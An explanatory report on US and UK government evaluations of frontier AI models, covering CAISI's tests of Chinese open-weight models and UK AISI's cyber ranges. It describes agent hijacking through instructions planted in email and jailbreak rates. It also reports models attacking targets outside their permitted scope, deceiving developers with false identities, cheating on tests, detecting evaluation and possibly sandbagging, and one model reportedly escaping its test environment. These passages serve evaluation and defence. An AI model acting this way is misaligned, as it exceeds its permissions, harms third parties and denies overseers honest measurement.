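Biosecurity experts cautiously welcomed the November policy. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relayed their comments from the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considered screening necessary but wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. Endy also worried that NIST has to do a lot quickly without guaranteed funding. If that funding falls short, NIST, which also houses CAISI, would lack money to test the screening systems the policy depends on.

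## Testing foreign models: the US evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi

CAISI keeps most of its work on American models private, but it has published detailed evaluations of Chinese ones. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted by Khanna, told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". These evaluations are the best public guide to how CAISI tests a model. They also present claims about price and popularity alongside security findings, which has led critics to accuse the government of promoting American products.

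### What CAISI measured in DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek is a Chinese developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its later version R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

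| Measure | DeepSeek | American comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles solved (Cybench) | V3.1: 40% | GPT-5: 73.5% |
| Software problems fixed (SWE-Bench Verified) | V3.1: 54.8% | Opus 4: 66.7% |
| Cost of similar performance | V3.1 | GPT-5-mini: 35% less on average |
| Agents hijacked | R1-0528: 12 times as likely | US frontier models |
| Malicious requests answered after a jailbreak | R1-0528: 94% | US reference models: 8% |
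| Misleading Party narratives repeated | Four times as many | US reference models |
| Adoption | Downloads up nearly 1,000% since January 2025 | None |

CAISI published the exact hacking and software scores in a table that December, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the cheaper American model. CAISI summarized the same results by saying that the best US model solved "over 20% more tasks", which is easy to misread as a gap in percentage points. In software, 66.7% is 22% more than 54.8%, but only 12 percentage points higher.

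A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, so a model with a high jailbreak score is more helpful to a user who wants to harm others. Hijacking harms an honest user, whose AI agent follows a stranger's instructions. Adoption doesn't measure how safe a model is, but it affects how many people the model's weaknesses could reach.

The political test used 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives some of the rates behind the "four times" figure. V3.1 repeated misleading narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models. An American using V3.1 in English would therefore get only two or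 three more such answers per hundred questions on these subjects.

### How one test becomes "12 times more likely"

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to summarise the day's email, and an attacker has sent a message containing an instruction to send the user's login code to an outside address. If the agent sends the code, the attacker has hijacked it. The attack works because an agent receives its user's instructions and the text it is reading as a single input, and may not tell them apart.

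In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the centre's staff describe how they tested an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for this weakness. They used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich, and added more dangerous attacks of their own. The DeepSeek tests may have differed in detail, but a headline ratio takes the same steps:

1. Evaluators give the agent an ordinary task and plant a malicious instruction in the data it will read.
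2. They count the attack as a success if the agent carries out the malicious instruction.
3. They repeat this with many combinations of task and attack. The share that succeed is the attack success rate.
4. They do the same with other models and divide one model's rate by another's.

The "12 times" figure is an average for R1-0528 across several kinds of attack. According to Ticong, R1 tried to send out login codes in 37% of tests and the American models in 4%, so R1 was about nine times as likely to do it. Daily Security Review reports that V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading American model in none, so results like this can't be expressed as a ratio.

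A ratio doesn't show how often either model fails, since "12 times as likely" could mean rates of 12% and 1%, or 60% and 5%. The ratio also depends on how good the attacks are. When CAISI and UK AISI wrote new attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate rose from 11% to 81%. No other model could have been 12 times as vulnerable to those attacks, because its rate would have to exceed 100%. A large ratio is possible only when most of the attacks fail against the better model, and a determined attacker might find attacks that succeed.

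Repeated attempts shrink the ratio as well. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with a 4% chance of success would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts, and one with a 37% chance would be almost certain to. The ratio would fall from about 9 to about 1.6. Real attempts are not fully independent. When CAISI tried five attacks on Claude 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, less than it would have if the attempts were independent.

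R1-0528 was much easier to hijack than the American models with the attacks CAISI used. A company choosing an agent to handle its email would still need to check how often the American models failed before deciding that any of them is safe.

### From separate scores to months behind

CAISI's next evaluation, in December 2025, covered Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On one mathematics benchmark, Kimi beat all six models in the comparison, scoring 93.1% to GPT-5's 91.8%. On Cybench, it scored 40%, the same as V3.1.

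CAISI also tested how much Kimi agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points in four languages. On average, the model agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English, and fewer in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions since the DeepSeek report, so the percentages in the two reports aren't comparable.

With DeepSeek V4 Pro, in spring 2026, CAISI began to combine its benchmarks into a single estimate of ability. It adapted item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. Here the models are the students. If model i has ability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the chance that the model solves the task is

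pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference of 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance. On one that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 99% of the time, so the gap between the two models looks much smaller on easy benchmarks.

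CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and roughly as capable as GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results put it level with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which were about two months old. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 90% | 97% |
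| SWE-Bench Verified (public software test) | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (CAISI's private software test) | 78% | 41% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 32% | 32%, estimated from a sample |

V4 Pro scored 74% on the public software test and 44% on PortBench, the private one. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, fell by about as much, so the drop may not mean that V4 Pro's developer trained it on the public questions. PortBench may be harder, which would make it better at separating strong models from weak ones.

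CAISI published its V4 Pro evaluation on 1 May 2026, and it seems to have been the last before the White House halted CAISI's public reports in June. It covered only ability and cost, so results on political narratives were already missing from one evaluation before the halt, although Khanna did not complain about their absence until August.

The halt either ended quickly for Chinese models or never applied to them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, found GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 in hacking. GLM-5.2 was released about six months after GPT-5.2 and about four months after Opus 4.6.

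GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 Pro on seven of the eight benchmarks with results for both, despite the apparently rapid progress since V4 Pro. Small differences in scores can evidently shift estimates in months a good deal, so officials shouldn't plan around the difference between six and eight months.

CAISI had also improved its hijacking test. For each model, it now used a practice set to find the strongest of 31 public attacks, then tested that attack on separate cases. It also used an automated system to keep writing new attacks for each model. The public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, and it withstood the automated ones for longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed-weight American models.

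When testing safeguards, CAISI began to measure how much useful detail an answer contained as well as whether the model answered. Measuring detail matters because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then write nonsense. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused to develop working attacks on software when the request was not framed as openly malicious.

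On 23 July, CAISI and UK AISI published a test of Moonshot's newer Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious result, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On a simulated corporate network, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

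### Testing a model that anyone can download

CAISI can test a published open-weight model without anyone's permission, though it needs the developer's agreement to test an unreleased American model. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. They never used the service run by Z.ai, the model's developer, so Z.ai could not see the questions or alter the model during the test.

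Evaluators working without the developer's help could set up a model incorrectly and underestimate its abilities. To reduce this risk, CAISI used the recommended settings and reproduced some of the developer's published scores. It also used a mathematics prompt supplied by Z.ai, and GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it.

Safeguards are harder to compare fairly. CAISI tested the American models with their filters off to measure ability and on to measure safety. An open-weight model run at home has no such filters, only the refusals its developer trained into it, which users can also remove. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, so the safeguard scores measure only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts. Someone who alters the weights could get more help.

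The larger difference is that officials can do less with the result. When an American company submits a model before release, officials can ask it to delay the release or strengthen the safeguards. They don't have that influence over Moonshot, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI and UK AISI published their results on 23 July, so an alarming finding would have given the public at most four days' warning before the weights were due.

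Khanna wrote that K3 escaped a test environment in August and reached the open internet. He asked Lutnick how the Commerce Department would prevent similar incidents with future Chinese models. Evaluations alone can't prevent them, because they don't give the department control over what a Chinese company publishes.

These evaluations can help defenders prepare. If open-weight models reach a given level of hacking ability four to eight months after American ones, defenders have roughly that long to repair software after an American model proves able to attack it. The lag may be longer for the strongest abilities. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back, scored 57% on ExploitBench, well above Kimi K3.

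### Security research or industrial policy

The Commerce Department's language made the DeepSeek report easy to read as a sales pitch for American AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The report also referred to Chinese models as "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025).

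Eric Hartford wrote the most detailed attack, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, which calls the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford develops open models, including some he describes as uncensored, so he has an interest in their reputation, but several of his points are good.

He argues that CAISI blurred the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends users' prompts to China, and its weights, which people can run on their own machines without sending prompts anywhere. He also notes that CAISI found no backdoor. Both points weaken any claim that downloading DeepSeek lets China spy on you, but they don't undercut the hijacking result, because an agent on a private server can still follow instructions in a malicious email.

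Hartford also objects that CAISI left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama and France's Mistral. He overlooks gpt-oss, an open-weight model that CAISI did include. But one such model is too few to show whether DeepSeek was easy to misuse because it was Chinese, because it was open or because its developer had done little safety training. GLM-5.2's much better result on hijacking suggests that being Chinese and open-weight doesn't by itself make a model easy to hijack.

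He is less persuasive on cost. He writes that CAISI "allegedly" found DeepSeek more expensive per token, the unit of text that developers charge for, but CAISI had compared the cost of reaching similar performance, which can differ a lot from the price per token. At the prices CAISI listed for 2026, a task that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost $2.09 with V4 Pro and $1.20 with GPT-5.4 mini. If the provider had already stored the text being read, the task would cost $0.36 with V4 Pro and $0.53 with GPT-5.4 mini. The comparison also depends on which American model CAISI picks. It paired V3.1 with GPT-5-mini to match their performance, and acknowledged the limits of that approach.

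Hartford also complains that outsiders can't check the private benchmarks, although keeping them secret stops developers from training on the questions. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and it has published its changes to AgentDojo for others to use. It could also let a university outside the project check the private questions.

Chinese models sometimes do well on CAISI's tests, which is the best evidence that CAISI did not rig them to favor American companies. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI published this seven months after the government had advertised DeepSeek's higher costs.

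CAISI's choice of what to test is more open to criticism. It measured whether models repeat Chinese government narratives but did not run the same test for American ones. That may be reasonable given CAISI's instructions, but the results can't show which country's models are more politically neutral. Price and popularity also belong in a report on competition more than in one on security, unless CAISI uses them to estimate how many people a security weakness will affect. Publishing the competition and security findings separately would take little extra work and make the security findings easier for other countries to trust.

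### What other researchers have found

Independent researchers have confirmed the political finding more clearly than the others. *Inside the Black Box* (2026) describes a study in which Stanford and Princeton researchers asked four Chinese and five American models 145 politically sensitive questions and repeated the experiment more than 100 times. DeepSeek gave inaccurate answers 22% of the time, while no American model exceeded 10%. The Chinese models censored their answers in English too. In *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, Lin and Sadeghi (2025) found that five Chinese chatbots failed to give accurate information 60% of the time when asked about false claims that Beijing promotes.

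American models have a milder form of the same problem. In a later audit by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, Meta's chatbot repeated false pro-China claims 10% of the time in English and 25% in Mandarin. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, and cites evidence in *Nature* that Chinese state media gets into training data. Some of the bias CAISI measured may therefore come from Chinese-language training text rather than from anything DeepSeek did deliberately.

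Even Hartford accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than American ones with heavy safety training, and attributes this to a smaller budget. But he was commenting on CAISI's results, not reporting his own tests.

Outside evaluators disagree more about ability. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, placed Kimi K2 Thinking second in the world, just behind GPT-5, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025). CAISI gave more attention to hacking and software tasks, where Kimi was well behind. Its evaluation is therefore more useful to an official worried about cyberattacks, though a buyer who wants help with mathematics could reasonably follow the Artificial Analysis ranking.

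No outside group seems to have repeated the "12 times" comparison. The nearest evidence comes from a public competition to hijack AI agents, which the security company Gray Swan ran and CAISI helped to analyse. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. This supports the idea that some models are harder to hijack whatever attack is used, but it doesn't confirm the size of DeepSeek's disadvantage.

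## Cyberattack ability: the UK's simulated networks and joint tests

UK AISI, CAISI's partner in the test of Kimi K3, publishes some of the most detailed measurements of how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. In April 2026, a model took over one of UK AISI's simulated company networks for the first time. By December, two models had taken over a much better protected network in every run they finished. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would do this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The results are strong evidence that models are improving quickly, but weaker evidence of how well they would do in real attacks, because no people were defending either network.

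### Who sets priorities, tests and receives the results

UK AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. NCSC advises UK AISI on how to design its simulated networks. UK AISI runs the models, and NCSC then publishes advice for businesses that takes account of the results.

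UK AISI publishes its own research agenda. It says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, so ministers and officials are its main audience. They may soon have a more direct say. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee that he will chair, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

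When the government gave UK AISI its present name in February 2025, it announced a team on criminal misuse of AI that would work with the Home Office. It also announced a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence. UK AISI has since published a method for measuring how much models could help with three kinds of fraud and cybercrime. The government has said much less about what the defence and intelligence bodies contribute or receive. Intelligence analysts could easily get the results through NCSC, but the public can't tell how they use those results.

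### Single tasks and the 80% time horizon

The simplest cyber test is a capture-the-flag task, in which a model has to find a weakness in a small, self-contained system and use it to retrieve a hidden "flag". UK AISI sorts these tasks into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed expert tasks 73% of the time.

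A success rate depends on how hard the chosen tasks are, and it stops being useful when models solve nearly all of them. UK AISI therefore also estimates how long a task a model can complete reliably. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method:

1. Staff give each task a length, which is the time a human expert would need. They timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.
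2. They run a model on all the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens for each.
3. From the success rates, they estimate the length of task at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. This is its 80% time horizon.
4. They repeat this for the leading models of each period and fit a curve to find how fast the horizon is growing.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, which means it would succeed four times out of five on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, however long the model takes.

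In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. A 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes in a year at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Leaving any single model out of the February calculation gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. UK AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering tasks, using figures from METR, a research non-profit.

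Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either cyber trend predicted, but UK AISI couldn't measure how much better. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, with the longest taking 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Few experts had attempted those six tasks, so the time estimates are also uncertain.

### A 32-step attack

Completing an attack is harder than succeeding at separate tasks. A model with an 80% chance of succeeding at each of five independent tasks has only a 33% chance of completing all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). UK AISI therefore uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where attacks can do no harm.

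One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly protected company network. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would take 20 hours. A model may use up to 100 million tokens. Staff record how many steps it completes, so a failed run still provides some information.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. In May UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of 10. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range with industrial control systems, in three of 10 attempts. The April version had got stuck on Cooling Tower's ordinary computers, so its failure was weak evidence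 about whether it could attack the industrial control systems.

Completion rates on a long attack can rise suddenly, because a small gain in reliability at each step can double the number of completed attacks. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and independent. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would finish about 3% of its runs. To finish 30%, it would need a success rate of 96.3% per step, and to finish 60% it would need 98.4%. These figures are only illustrative, since real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry some of them.

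Ten runs are also too few to measure a completion rate precisely. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well.

| Finished | Model on The Last Ones | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | Mythos Preview (April), GPT-5.5 (May) | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 | Newer version of Mythos Preview (May) | 26–88% |

If a model finishes three of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap a lot. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, two equally good versions with nine successes between them would differ by at least this much 37% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is a further reason to think it was better. The single completion in ten attempts that UK AISI and CAISI reported for Kimi K3 is less certain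 still, since it fits any true rate from 0.3% to 45%.

With 100 runs per model, rates of 30% and 60% would have confidence intervals of about 21–40% and 50–70%, which don't overlap. But those runs could use 10 billion tokens per model.

For a defender, the exact success rate may matter less than the fact that it is above zero. An attacker whose model succeeds 7% of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, unless a failed attempt alerts somebody.

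### Attacks that nobody asked for

In September 2026, the month OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). UK AISI gave the model an ordinary cyber test and checked whether it attacked anything outside the test. Another AI system simulated the whole environment, so the model could not reach any real target. Staff had also turned off the filters that normally block such attacks.

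GPT-6 Astra carried out more of these attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, two earlier OpenAI models. It invented false identities to deceive software developers and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model still occasionally did this after UK AISI rewrote its instructions to limit the scope to certain local systems.

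A capability evaluation doesn't measure this behaviour, because how well a model can hack doesn't determine whether it attacks only the systems it has permission to attack. Officials worried about criminals need to know what a model can do, while a company that runs agents on its own network also needs to know how they behave.

### Zero Energy

The newest range, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and NCSC helped review its security architecture. The main difference from The Last Ones is that the designers did not deliberately leave a route for the attacker to find, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

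A model starts with a network connection but no login. It has to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research section without hints. UK AISI again turned off the developer's cyber safeguards.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

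Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, the figure some headlines reported, and its median run took about three times as long. After 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate could still be as low as 74%, but this is a much clearer result than three successes in ten.

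UK AISI found the models' methods as striking as their scores. The models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test those hypotheses and built their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

However, the network was less secure than its designers intended. A wrongly configured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines, though they still had no login. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence of what these models can do once inside a network than of whether they can break in. UK AISI plans to strengthen the separation between parts of the network and to test models from both inside and outside.

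### What a range leaves out

The largest omission from the simulated networks is a defender. In The Last Ones, nobody monitors the network, so a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy has software that automatically detects some attacks, but it has no security staff, and no human or AI responds to an intrusion.

This matters more for slow attacks than for fast ones. Suppose, with an invented number, that security staff have a 5% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and always remove one they notice. An attack that takes 15.4 hours would go unnoticed 45% of the time, but one that takes 42.6 hours only 11%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run on the range, but with even this modest defence GPT-6.2 Astra, the faster model, would succeed four times as often. The calculation assumes that the models would behave the same way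 if someone were looking for them, but they might work more quietly and slowly.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) experiments with adding an AI defender to the network that the AI attacker targets. UK AISI said in April that it would also build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, because undefended ranges would soon be so easy that they could no longer distinguish between the best models.

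Zero Energy also differs from a real company in ways that don't involve defenders. The attack was easier because the software lacked the latest security updates and UK AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login details, as it did not work well in the simulation. But the attack was also harder because the network had no careless employees or forgotten old computers, which are often an attacker's best way in. Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

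### From a result to advice

NCSC published a post by Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), alongside the Zero Energy results. Haigh wrote that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks on their own. He also wrote that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

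To give advice based on this, NCSC needed to estimate when attackers would have such a model. Developers can restrict access to their strongest models, but not to open-weight ones. Haigh used UK AISI's finding that open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading ones, and concluded that models with abilities like Astra's would probably be freely available during 2027. UK AISI's published range in July was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

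Haigh advised organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier. He also told them to:

- take systems off the internet if they don't need to be on it
- repair vulnerabilities within hours rather than days
- watch continuously for intruders, and plan how to isolate and restore systems
- replace old systems that nobody can scan, update or monitor, or take them offline
- use passkeys, protect administrators' accounts and keep tested backups.

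He acknowledged that none of this was new. An organisation should do these things whether GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is 74% or 100%, so the test mainly affects how urgently to act and how much to spend. A minister or company director who has postponed replacing an old system now knows roughly when the delay could become much more dangerous.

NCSC also has evidence from real attacks, which may support the advice better than Zero Energy does. It has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and had no abilities that ordinary criminals lack, but they worked faster, more persistently and at low cost. This fits NCSC's judgement in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals but "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Prompt repairs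 and fewer exposed systems defend well against such attacks, but it's less clear how well they would work against a model that invents new techniques, as the Astra models did on the range.

UK AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used models defensively, to search its own cloud systems for configuration mistakes.

### Why a test can misjudge a model

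NCSC's reasoning depends on UK AISI having measured the models correctly. Several problems can make test scores too low or too high, in biology and other fields as well as in cybersecurity.

A model may score badly because evaluators did not elicit its full ability. For instance, it may refuse a task or fail to operate its tools. The score doesn't show why a model failed, so evaluators have to read the transcript, the record of what the model did. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found both refusals and errors in using tools. If a model refuses three of ten tasks and solves four of the other seven, its score is 40%, but its success rate on the tasks it attempted is 57%. UK AISI still tests with a fairly simple agent setup and expects that a better setup, or a person guiding the model, could improve on the Zero Energy results.

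Evaluators may also stop a model too soon. UK AISI explains that more compute made little difference until recently, because models got stuck early and stayed stuck, but newer models keep making progress. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* found in July 2026 that raising the compute limit changed both the measured ability of agents and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. Success rates rose by up to 25% across seven benchmarks, and newer models gained the most, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

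The cyber tests show the same effect. GPT-5.5 failed some attempts at one of the six longest tasks when it had 2.5 million tokens, but solved it every time without the limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit in the time-horizon tests. UK AISI sensibly keeps that limit so it can compare new models with old ones on equal terms. But a fixed limit holds back newer models more than older ones, so the estimated doubling time may be too long.

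Some models can detect that they are being tested. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, could identify the institute by name. The agent also inferred who one of the human operators was, despite the staff's initial precautions. A model that detects a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than usual.

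UK AISI named this as the main limitation of its September test of GPT-6 Astra. The model often asked permission before it attacked, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. The model sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A model might attack more freely than it would in real use if it thinks nothing around it is real, or hold back if it suspects it is being tested. The test therefore can't reliably measure how often the model would attack in real use, although UK AISI thought the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

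Cheating can make a score too high. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For example, an agent might find the flag in the testing software instead of breaking into the target, and an automatic scorer would count this as a success. Reading transcripts helps here too, but a single run on a range can produce far more text than a person could read closely.

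Making a test safer can make it less realistic. UK AISI used to give agents internet access in some tests because real attackers have it. It tightened that access after agents in its July 2026 runs acted against real targets, as *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. The models had no internet access when they attacked Zero Energy, so they could not look up documentation or download tools as a criminal could.

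UK AISI calls the Zero Energy scores "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' ability on this network, since the test's budget, agent setup and lack of internet access all held them back. The claim can't reasonably be extended to real companies, because the test network had no defenders and a faulty router, which could matter more than those limits.

### When several teams test the same model

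Another way to catch such problems is to have more than one team test the model. The UK and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models jointly. They tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results that November and December respectively. Both models' abilities are now far out of date, so the tests matter mainly because they showed that two governments could examine an unreleased model together.

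More recent results show how much the choice of test matters. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking. UK AISI found the same on its short tasks, but on its ranges the model was only about as good as Opus 4.5, which was three months older than Opus 4.6. These findings are consistent. A range requires a model to plan and recover from mistakes over a long attack, and GLM-5.2 seems to have been weaker at that than at the separate skills tested in short tasks.

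The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also varies by test. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, reports smaller gains on challenges that involve real software and hardware.

| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
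| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

A single range tests a model on one very long task, so a moderate improvement can turn certain failure into certain success. Irregular's challenges vary in difficulty, which makes them better for measuring the size of an improvement, and the results on its elite challenges show that GPT-6 Astra still had limits. Both tests support the conclusion that the newer model is considerably better at hacking, but they don't establish how many times better.

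Teams can get different scores on the same questions if they use different software, token limits or prompts. The prompt alone affected GLM-5.2's mathematics score. An international network of government institutes has been trying to find and reduce such differences. According to UK AISI, the network began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States as members.

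For the network's first joint exercise, the American, British, Japanese and Singaporean institutes led tests of a model from Meta's Llama 3 family. According to Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, they wanted to find the best testing method and used two tools, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. If two tools give the same model different scores, the difference has to come from the tests.

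The next exercise also varied the language. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Members translated 6,000 prompts, ran more than 130,000 prompts about cybersecurity and gave the models 40 cyber tasks to carry out as agents. A translated question may be easier or harder than the original, and a model may have learned to refuse a dangerous request in English but not in another language. A low score in one language could come from a poor translation or from a weakness in the model, and fluent speakers have to read the answers to find out which.

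In a third exercise, which UK AISI reported in July 2025, the institutes tested agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. Teams have to agree on more settings for an agent than for a chatbot, including the agent's tools, how many steps it may take and whether it may retry after failing.

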